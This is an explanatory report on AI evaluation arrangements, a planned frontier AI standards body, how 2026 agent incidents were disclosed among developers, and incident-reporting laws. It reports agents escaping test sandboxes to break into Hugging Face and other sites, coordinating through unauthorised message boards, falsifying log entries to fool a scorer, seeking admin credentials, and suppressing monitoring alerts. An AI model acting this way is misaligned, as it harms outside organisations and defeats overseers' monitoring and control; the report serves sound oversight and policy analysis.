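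OpenAI provides assessors such as Apollo and Transluce with computing power and tools. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, OpenAI's earlier rules for outside testing were that it paid assessors in money or subsidised computing, and that payment never depended on whether the results were favourable. An assessor that hopes for another contract may still prefer not to offend the developer.

Because the first assessments are short, OpenAI can drop an unwelcome assessor by letting the agreement run out. Anthropic called the access it grants permanent, but no law requires it to keep that promise. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that at the end of November Amodei himself proposed that Congress require embedded evaluators and independent audits. He said that only a legal mandate could ensure that everyone complied.

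Evaluators can avoid this dependence by testing only models that anyone can buy or download. In December the start-up Gray Swan published a ranking of models by how often they cheat on tests instead of completing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments and controls the conclusions. It can criticise developers that would never give it internal access, including Chinese ones, but it sees no more of their internal practices than a customer does.

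### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The organisation is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

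*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李) gives the fullest account of the Authority. The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should keep their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its planners haven't decided whether it should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, but some planners doubt that the center has enough resources.

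The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled because a draft White House order lacked support within the administration. The companies then decided to proceed on their own and hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In early December, Ya Libnan described the industry as still having "no real enforcement".

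The Authority is modeled on FINRA, which regulates US brokers on the industry's behalf. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and these threats are credible because the law requires most brokers to belong to it. The Authority's founders have not specified its enforcement powers. Without a similar law, a developer could avoid any penalty by not joining.

Membership is also undecided. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, are not expected to be assessed in the first round. The standards might apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products.

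The Authority could still solve some of the problems with embedded evaluation. If it assigned accredited auditors to developers, the auditors would depend less on pleasing the companies they assessed. Common tests would make results easier to compare, and common reporting rules would make it harder to leave out awkward failures. Hassabis argues that the Authority needs industry money to hire skilled staff and pay for computing power, but it would then depend on the companies it supervised. The planners have considered Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, as a scientific adviser. She would bring expertise, but she might help set the rules for accrediting METR.

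Opponents fear that established companies would use the standards to keep newcomers out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, made a similar complaint about Amodei's proposal for compulsory audits, arguing that large developers can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. A $10 million audit would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales, but 20% at one with $50 million. The antitrust officials who suspected "moat-digging" had a similar concern.

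Applying the rules only to models above a capability threshold would spare most small companies. But the founders would influence the threshold and could set it just low enough to catch a promising competitor. Safety advocates also point out that small models can be dangerous, especially if users can download them and remove their safeguards. Letting an independent body set the threshold would answer much of the objection about newcomers, but it would take power from the companies that fund the Authority.

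The arrangements differ most in what reviewers can see. None of those already running lets a reviewer stop a release:

| Arrangement | Who reviews | What reviewers see | What they publish | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise of 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic review each other | Commercial models with some filters relaxed | A report by each company | Bad publicity |
| Proposed mutual testing, no signature reported | OpenAI and Anthropic | Commercial models | No terms reported | No terms reported, but possibly greater legal liability |
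| OpenAI's pilot of summer 2026 | METR and Redwood | Internal code, documents and some staff | A summary that OpenAI could redact | Repairs by OpenAI, not verified by the reviewers |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Six METR employees | Almost everything except user data, legal matters and model architecture | METR's analysis, with redactions in preset categories | Bad publicity |
| OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Selected models, data and records | Findings, with different restrictions for each assessor | Bad publicity |
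| Gray Swan's ranking | Gray Swan | Models available to the public | Scores for each model | A poor ranking |
| Planned Standards Authority | Accredited auditors, perhaps also its own testers | Models before release | Undecided | Undecided |

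## How news of the 2026 AI incidents reached other developers

Many of the AI incidents of 2026 happened inside tests that rivals and most outside reviewers couldn't see. Other developers learned of them only when the company running the test, the organisation its models had reached, a contractor or a journalist chose to disclose them. Several of those involved have since explained publicly how they found out, which shows part of how the news spread between developers.

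### How long disclosure took

These are the main cases:

| Incident | When it happened | When the operator found it | When the affected party knew | When it became public | Who spoke first | Delay before it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, through its own detection | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face | 3 days, and 8 for OpenAI's role |
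| Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Meta's incident | – | – | – | 5 August | – | – |
| Google's incident | May | – | – | About 19 September | The press | About 4 months |
| Incident at Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September | – | – | 84 days before the government knew |
| Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | By 9 October | Anthropic | About 83 days |
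| Claude's visa forms | May and August | – | 8 October | By 9 October | Anthropic | More than 4 months for the May form |
| Agents probed Epoch AI's website | From 20 October | – | Epoch AI detected it itself | 13 November | Epoch AI and the tester, on the same day | 24 days |

In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the false tip. The company discovered it after 72 days and told the police 9 days later, according to the dates in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). The police were unlikely to notice the tip themselves because a spam filter had stopped it before detectives saw it. Most of the delay for the earliest of Anthropic's three break-ins also came before the company detected it, since Anthropic notified the organisations three days after finding the incidents.

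The dates of the visa forms are less certain. PJ Media cites a State Department official who placed 19 of the 20 forms in August 2025 and one in May 2026, but *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) dates them all to May and August 2026. The 19 forms went unreported for either one to two months or more than a year, depending on which account is correct. Anthropic's public account didn't name the agency, and the State Department itself supplied the numbers. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had also tried to gain access to a range of government websites.

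The table can't show how often companies disclose their incidents, because it leaves out incidents that companies hid or never found. The same is true of a longer list compiled by the security company Manifold, which covers 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days.

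The median delay for all incidents is probably longer, because the slowest disclosures are still to come. Suppose ten incidents happen on the same day and companies disclose them after 10, 20, 30, 50, 70, 90, 150, 200, 250 and 300 days. Someone who counts after 100 days finds six disclosures with a median delay of 40 days, but the median for all ten is 80 days. If companies never disclose some incidents, even a much later count will make disclosure look faster than it is.

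Nobody outside the companies knows how many cases are missing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. That number can't be compared directly with Manifold's 59, since many episodes may be trivial and a single incident can include hundreds of episodes. But it suggests that the public cases are a small selection of what the companies have on record.

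### How OpenAI discovered its own role

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI describes what followed in its technical report of 26 August.

On 19 July an alert warned OpenAI of strange activity on its own network, which nothing at first connected with Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins after the break-in and had found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned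 that it was responsible.

The public warning reached OpenAI within a day but didn't lead it to identify its own models as the attackers. OpenAI and Hugging Face recognised the connection when they compared unpublished details. If OpenAI hadn't contacted Hugging Face, or if Hugging Face hadn't shared its findings, each might have kept investigating its own half of the same incident.

In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August report makes that claim look weaker, because the alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and concerned separate actions against OpenAI's own systems.

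OpenAI also had earlier chances to notice. On 26 May its agents got onto the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and gaining access they shouldn't have had. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out a shared software service, staff found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents were online again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

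The events of May and June were already safety incidents, although they harmed no outsider on the scale of the July attack. A warning about them could have helped other developers. Anthropic's tests had an open internet connection during part of this period, and a message from OpenAI in late May might have led Anthropic to check two months sooner.

The lack of such a warning can be explained without assuming any reluctance to help rivals. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time. The company did report a flaw in the shared software to its maker, JFrog, on 6 July. Security staff have long-established habits for reporting software flaws to vendors, but there was no equally obvious recipient for the discovery that agents were cooperating without permission.

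### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July and gives OpenAI's disclosure as the reason, which makes this the clearest case of one developer learning from another. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified all three break-ins by 24 July.

Hugging Face had already reported an attack by an AI agent, but an outside criminal could have been running it. OpenAI's announcement added that the attacker was a developer's own model, which had escaped an internal cybersecurity test. This was useful to other developers because it suggested checking whether any of their own tests had reached the internet.

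Without that clue, the incidents would have been hard to find, because they involved only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. If its staff had read 1,000 runs chosen at random, they would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six.

The effect of OpenAI's disclosure continued into the autumn. In the October post that PJ Media quotes, Anthropic says it identified most of the newly reported cases through the review it had begun in July. It had first looked at tests in which internet access was supposed to be off, then at tests that deliberately allowed it. After finding nothing more as serious as the July incidents, it looked for milder cases. OpenAI's disclosure therefore probably led, indirectly, to the discovery of the visa forms and the false police tip, though Anthropic says only "most", so it may have found one of them in some other way.

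In July, Anthropic advised developers to test every possible route to the internet before a cybersecurity test starts, watch the logs while it runs, and tell the model which systems are off limits. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, so when Claude reached real companies, it mostly assumed they were part of the exercise. Developers could follow this advice without knowing how the models had broken in.

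In its post, Anthropic also compared itself favourably with OpenAI. It commended OpenAI for publishing, but noted that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out, whereas Claude had used a connection that was already open. It judged its own incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's training. This may well be right, but it shows a disadvantage of disclosing first, which is that a rival can then present its own failures as milder. Hugging Face, the victim, was more generous, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in a statement that OpenAI published with its announcement.

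It is much less clear what led to the other disclosures. Meta's incident became public six days after Anthropic's post, and Google confirmed its own in September after a press report. This sequence alone doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI prompted either company to search. Both may already have been investigating, or someone else may have told them. The press report is the only apparent prompt for Google in the known sequence, and it would explain when Google confirmed the incident but not when Google first knew about it.

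### A contractor with several developers as customers

Some of the news travelled through Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for leading AI developers. All three of Anthropic's July incidents occurred in or through Irregular's test environment, and Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that, after working on the problem with one customer, the company switched off the faulty test and went through its logs. The company found that the same test had affected "a few" customers.

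The test asked a model to play a dishonest employee attacking a made-up company. Irregular had unknowingly given that company a name that matched a real web domain, and the test environment had internet access. Most models attacked the simulated company as intended, but in a handful of runs, usually after hundreds of steps, a model attacked the real one.

OpenAI was one of the other customers. Noqta, a technology site, describes an OpenAI model that mistook a real website for its fictional target because the two shared a name, and dates Irregular's report of it to 29 July. That was two days after Anthropic notified Irregular. The dates fit Irregular's account that one customer's problem led to a search that turned up others. But Irregular's post names no customers, so it doesn't establish which customer's case led to which discovery, or whether Meta or Google was among the customers.

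Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. A developer that found a single strange run might therefore have dismissed it as a fluke. As a contractor to both Anthropic and OpenAI, Irregular could check whether the same test had misfired elsewhere, without the two companies having to trust each other or sign a sharing agreement.

Shared contractors also spread the fault itself. Suppose four developers each build their own test, and each test has a 5% chance of an accidental internet connection. The chance that at least one has the fault is about 19%, and finding it at one developer doesn't show whether the other three have it. If all four buy the same test, the chance falls to 5%, but the fault would affect all of them. The average number of affected developers is 0.2 in both cases. With a shared test, however, one discovery can lead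 to a fix for all four, provided the contractor tells the others.

Irregular's reach extended only to its customers, so a developer that used another contractor, or ran similar tests itself, had to wait for somebody to publish. Irregular says it held its own post until all the customers concerned had commented publicly, out of respect for their processes. This was a reasonable courtesy, since clients might otherwise stop confiding in it, but it meant that the party with the best view across companies published last. Irregular was also in the position of the middle player in Nava's survey, who connects two others and can hold back what passes between them.

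Irregular says in its post that all the later disclosures concerned the same underlying issue that one customer had made public on 30 July, and weren't materially separate incidents. The claim favours Irregular, because one faulty test sounds better than several incidents. For the companies whose systems the models entered, each intrusion is a separate harm, but someone trying to learn how many different things can go wrong would count several disclosures with one cause only once.

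Developers can also learn of incidents through government testers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its tests had acted maliciously on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Before publishing, it notified GitHub, helped remove what the agents had left behind and contacted the other parties affected. It also planned an independent review by METR. According to Noqta, Anthropic responded that there had been no escape from a secure environment, while OpenAI described "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors" that went further than it had anticipated. A tester like AISI doesn't have to wait for customers' announcements, but it depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

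### What the investigations gave other developers

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

One way to judge these reports is to compare them with what outsiders had wanted to know. In July Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, listed questions that OpenAI's first account had left open, at a time when it was arguably under no legal duty to answer them. By the end of August it had answered most of them at least in part:

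| Question in July | Answer by the end of August |
|---|---|
| How well did the test environment contain the agents? | A software service that many tests shared gave them both a meeting place and a way out |
| What led the agents to cheat? | Many had accidentally received tasks that were impossible to solve |
| How did the models differ from the public versions? | They ran without the usual safeguards, and one was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release |
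| Had OpenAI seen anything similar before? | Yes, from May onwards |
| How long did detection take? | Six days after the attack ended, through an alert about other activity |
| How soon did OpenAI tell Hugging Face? | On the day it found the connection |
| When will testing resume? | Case by case, under new restrictions |

The independent investigators contributed most on the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. A developer that tests agents one at a time would miss this behaviour.

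Wijk and colleagues also corrected OpenAI's July explanation that the models broke in to obtain solutions to the test. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, because many had already found that their tasks were impossible. A developer that believed the July account might concentrate on hiding the answers, but agents with impossible tasks would still have a reason to look for ways to fool the scorer. Checking that every task has a solution would remove that reason.

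In about 7% of the records that the investigators examined, agents had falsified some entries about what they had done. All the falsification the investigators saw was small in scale, and where agents gave reasons, they were trying to deceive the scorer, not people. But searches for past incidents like Anthropic's rely on accurate test records, so the finding gives other developers a reason to keep a second set of logs that the agents can't reach.

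OpenAI's own report dealt more with repairs. The company put risky tests behind two separate layers of network controls, so that one mistake would no longer be enough to let an agent out. It also expanded the automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning, and says that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, and confirming the claims in its report was outside the investigators' remit. In a separate summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI described the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Rivals therefore couldn't assume that the problem would arise only with models much larger than their own.

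The largest gaps concern causes and decisions. Wijk and colleagues spent six days in total at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their work did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the company's investigation and planned repairs. They received more than a thousand complete records and took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the basic terms of the work, but the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

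METR has since said that a fuller investigation should let investigators trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's repairs would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For the Hugging Face attack, other developers have only OpenAI's account of both points. OpenAI reports that the agents that set up the new message board in July had been trained when an unintended message board and internet access were already available. This may have taught them to look for similar access later. In that case, a developer would need to secure its training environment as carefully as its tests.

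OpenAI also gave little explanation of why its staff had let the June test continue, and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms of access "extremely restrictive" and wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board. The board can investigate an accident without the airline's consent, whereas OpenAI chose the investigators and the period they examined.

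OpenAI's disclosure was unusually detailed compared with those of other companies. IT Brew reports that only 24% of the incidents in Manifold's list came with a full explanation of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version. Another developer can learn from most such disclosures that something went wrong, but not whether its own systems have the same weakness.

### When outsiders notice first

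In October the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs deliberately gave agents an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to ten nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and told them never to give up. The agents could visit Epoch's live website, where they looked for administrators' login details and posed as members of staff, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*.

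Epoch's staff noticed the traffic from the first episode, on 20 October, and set up a channel for the agents to write to them. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that they received 487 messages in three hours. Trajectory Labs moved the test to a copy of the website, but the agents twice got back to the real one. The firm suspended all its safety tests on 2 November. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the agents obtained no private data.

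Trajectory Labs said that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch had not verified this claim. Google received the findings, but Punto Informatico could not establish whether it had improved the model's safeguards. Other developers could read about the case from 13 November, when Trajectory Labs and Epoch published reports. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, notes that no regulator had required either report and that Trajectory Labs described its own failures in detail, including a gap in supervision when a manager went on medical leave.

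Neely argues that each organisation was disciplined by the certainty that the other would publish. This resembles the earlier example in which an affected company discloses because customers will probably find out anyway. Trajectory Labs knew that Epoch had records of the traffic, so silence would have gained it little. Other cases also support this argument. The public knew within weeks when the affected party had noticed the activity itself, as Epoch and Hugging Face had, but months went by when it hadn't, as with the Philadelphia police and the organisations that Claude broke into. But these are only a few cases, and incidents that a victim notices may also be easier for the operator to notice.

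The case also shows that publishing an account of an incident may not prevent a similar one. In August, Wijk and colleagues had described how agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and organised themselves through a message board. In October, the agents again had an impossible task and access to a live website, and they again set up a message board. Trajectory Labs had chosen the impossible task deliberately, to see whether the agents would respect restrictions, but had left the live website accessible to them by oversight.

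Outside observers can sometimes detect agents without knowing whose they are. *Incident Investigations*, a collection of reports by the nonprofit Transluce and its volunteers, describes a series of unusual newspaper searches that may have come from AI agents. Both the model and the operator are unknown, and an observer in that position can publish a warning but has nobody to notify. Another volunteer attributed attempts to get around website restrictions to the Chinese models MiniMax and GLM and to xAI's Grok, but did not establish that any had succeeded. The developers of these models do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so outside detection may be one of the few ways the Forum's members hear of the models' failures.

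### Voluntary deadlines

Disclosure deadlines usually run from when a company discovers an incident. The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange, for example, would allow 72 hours for notifying customers. If Anthropic had applied the same limit to notifying the Philadelphia police, the police would have heard about the false tip on 1 October, 75 days after the event, instead of on 7 October, 81 days after it. Such a deadline mainly prevents companies from delaying disclosure of incidents they know about, and it might even give them a reason not to look for incidents.

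Faster detection would have saved much more time. In its August report, OpenAI set internal targets for responding to worrying behaviour. Staff should be alerted within 30 minutes after monitoring detects it, and should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In its incident response plan, OpenAI also promises to settle who coordinates notices to affected parties, but it sets no time limit for sending them.

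Epoch has proposed that companies testing AI agents should, at minimum, get consent before a test, monitor it while it runs and report fully afterwards. Consent would have mattered particularly in Epoch's own case, because the owner of a website could have objected before the agents arrived. On 9 October the US government's new Super Intelligence Force demanded that AI companies disclose incidents immediately, though PJ Media points out that it specified no penalties.

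Immediate disclosure is less accurate, and a company may need time to close a weakness before describing it. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days was too long but that the right delay depends on the type of incident and on how long repairs take. If a full report would interfere with the response, Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a short notice first and the details later. METR similarly argues that a narrow first investigation could supply basic facts while a full one takes weeks or months.

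The events of July support this approach. OpenAI's preliminary account of 21 July was incomplete and partly wrong about the agents' motive, and a week later the company had to clarify that the "pre-release" model in it was a research prototype never intended for release. Anthropic still used the account, beginning its search two days after it came out and 34 days before OpenAI published the full report.

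## Reporting laws and the sanctions AI companies have met

A developer that misses a voluntary deadline for disclosing an incident risks little more than criticism. A government can set a deadline for every developer in its territory, fine those that miss it and warn other developers. Three American states have passed reporting laws for AI developers, but their definitions seem to leave out most of the incidents that became public in 2026.

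### What an authority can add

In an earlier example, two players saw someone withhold tokens, but only the other two could impose a fine, so the offender escaped. An official who hears from the witnesses and can impose the fine solves this problem. California, New York and Illinois each provide for a reporting channel open to both developers and the public, so a company that learns of a rival's incident could report it.

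Sharing incidents through a central authority also takes fewer connections. Twelve developers need 132 one-way links to warn one another directly, but only 24 if each reports to one office and the office warns each of them. If the office collects reports without passing anything on, no developer learns from another's failure.

To pay for enforcement, New York will divide the running costs of its office among the large developers, and the office can act against those that don't pay. This resembles Perc's punishment fund, which also fined contributors who didn't pay into it. Unlike an industry association, New York can charge every large developer whose models operate there.

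### The three state laws

The laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315. They apply to "frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All three require these companies to report a "critical safety incident", which they define in the same four ways:

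1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

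A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

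| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred |
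| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Date of effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |
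| First yearly summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

The starting dates for California and New York come from Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The starting date for Illinois is less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties that begin in 2028, but the act's section on reporting doesn't set its own starting date.

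California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, so a company may gain time by being slow to decide what it has seen. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours and start counting earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, the reporting period doesn't start while a company is unaware of the incident, as Anthropic was for 72 days after the false police tip.

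The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer counts as "large" if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of its revenue. By the deterrence condition, if the state has a 25% chance of discovering an unreported incident, this fine deters silence only when silence saves the company less than $250,000. In California and New York, the fine for failing to report applies only to large developers. Smaller companies that have trained a model above the computing threshold must also report, but these laws set no fine if they don't.

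A rival can inform the authorities but cannot enforce these laws itself. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under California's law, and New York's act creates no right for private parties to sue. Illinois's law can also be enforced only by the Attorney General, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The laws do little to help other developers learn from an incident. A report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, plus, in California and New York, whether the company was using the model internally. Officials may forward reports to other parts of government, but none of the three laws requires them to warn other developers, and the public can't obtain the reports through freedom of information requests. Each state must produce a yearly summary without company names, so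 an incident reported in January 2027 might not appear until California's summary of January 2028. A summary that arrives a year later is of little use to a developer whose tests contain the same fault, whereas Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's public account.

Illinois goes furthest in checking what companies do. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. The audit covers the company's safety framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The audit doesn't directly cover the separate duty to report those incidents, though an auditor who finds that a company ignored its own procedures may well come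 across an unreported one.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack qualified

In July, Arnold and Llerena applied the four categories to the attack on Hugging Face. The first three require physical injury or catastrophic harm, so they don't apply. The fourth applies only if every part of its definition is met.

The law requires the model to have used deceptive techniques against its developer. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and Arnold and Llerena thought this requirement was arguable. The August investigation by Wijk and colleagues gave both sides evidence. Some agents had falsified their records, but where they gave reasons, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer. The state could argue that this meant deceiving OpenAI, because the scorer belonged to the company, while OpenAI could answer that a scorer measures performance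 and is neither a control nor a form of monitoring.

The deception must also have taken place outside a test designed to elicit it. The attack happened during a test, but that test was meant to measure hacking skill on set tasks. Arnold and Llerena consider this requirement arguably met.

They think the last part, a materially increased catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to prove, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. On the other side, the Hugging Face attack involved both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, which are on the statutory list of dangerous conduct. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But the law concerns deaths and damage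 on a very large scale, and breaking into one company's servers falls far short of that.

GovAI notes that California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. Given the wording, that reading is defensible. The fourth category may fit a later case better. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), which summarises the state's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Those agents were interfering with monitoring itself, apparently during real work rather than a test. The state would still have to show deception and an increased catastrophic risk. Claude's visa forms and its false police tip seem to fall outside all four categories, because they caused no injury and, as described,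 involved no attempt to deceive Anthropic.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may have to investigate an incident thoroughly before it can tell whether the law requires a report, although the point of a report is to start such an investigation. They would require a report whenever an event is unexpected, reveals dangerous capabilities or exposes a failure of safety or security. The narrow categories could then apply to more burdensome disclosures. This proposal is open to the Frontier Model Forum's concern that trivial reports would make serious ones harder to find, and officials would need enough staff to sort them. But a report of a few sentences takes a company little effort to write.

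### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no $1 billion threshold for property damage. Its maximum fine for these developers is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

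GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack. This doesn't show that OpenAI was required to, since a company unsure of its duty has good reason to notify anyway. The EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with foreign governments that have signed confidentiality agreements. EU officials could therefore pass a report to the US government under such an agreement without any rival company seeing it.

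### Washington and Paris

The US Congress is considering a broader reporting law, the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July. It would require developers to report safety incidents, publish plans for managing severe risks and submit to independent review. As introduced, it would give developers 72 hours to report a loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt, a rule that would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. It would also replace the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that the bill was still in committee. Jay Obernolte, one of its sponsors, hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine it with related bills in time for a vote in December.

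The executive branch has relied on requests. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which had demanded immediate disclosure on 9 October, put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day the federal guidance on control incidents and near misses came out. According to Hoefer, it asks developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. It also creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with three federal agencies.

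Under this guidance, the Hugging Face attack would almost certainly count as a control incident, because agents took significant actions without instructions and broke through the limits set for them. But the guidance is voluntary, and the state laws, which carry fines, exclude most such cases. A developer can therefore usually keep quiet about an escape from a test without violating either.

Voluntary federal guidance could become binding indirectly, through California law. California may accept compliance with a federal guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the document's standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chose this route and then failed to follow the federal document would violate California law. But few companies would choose it if the federal document covered many more incidents than the state's rules.

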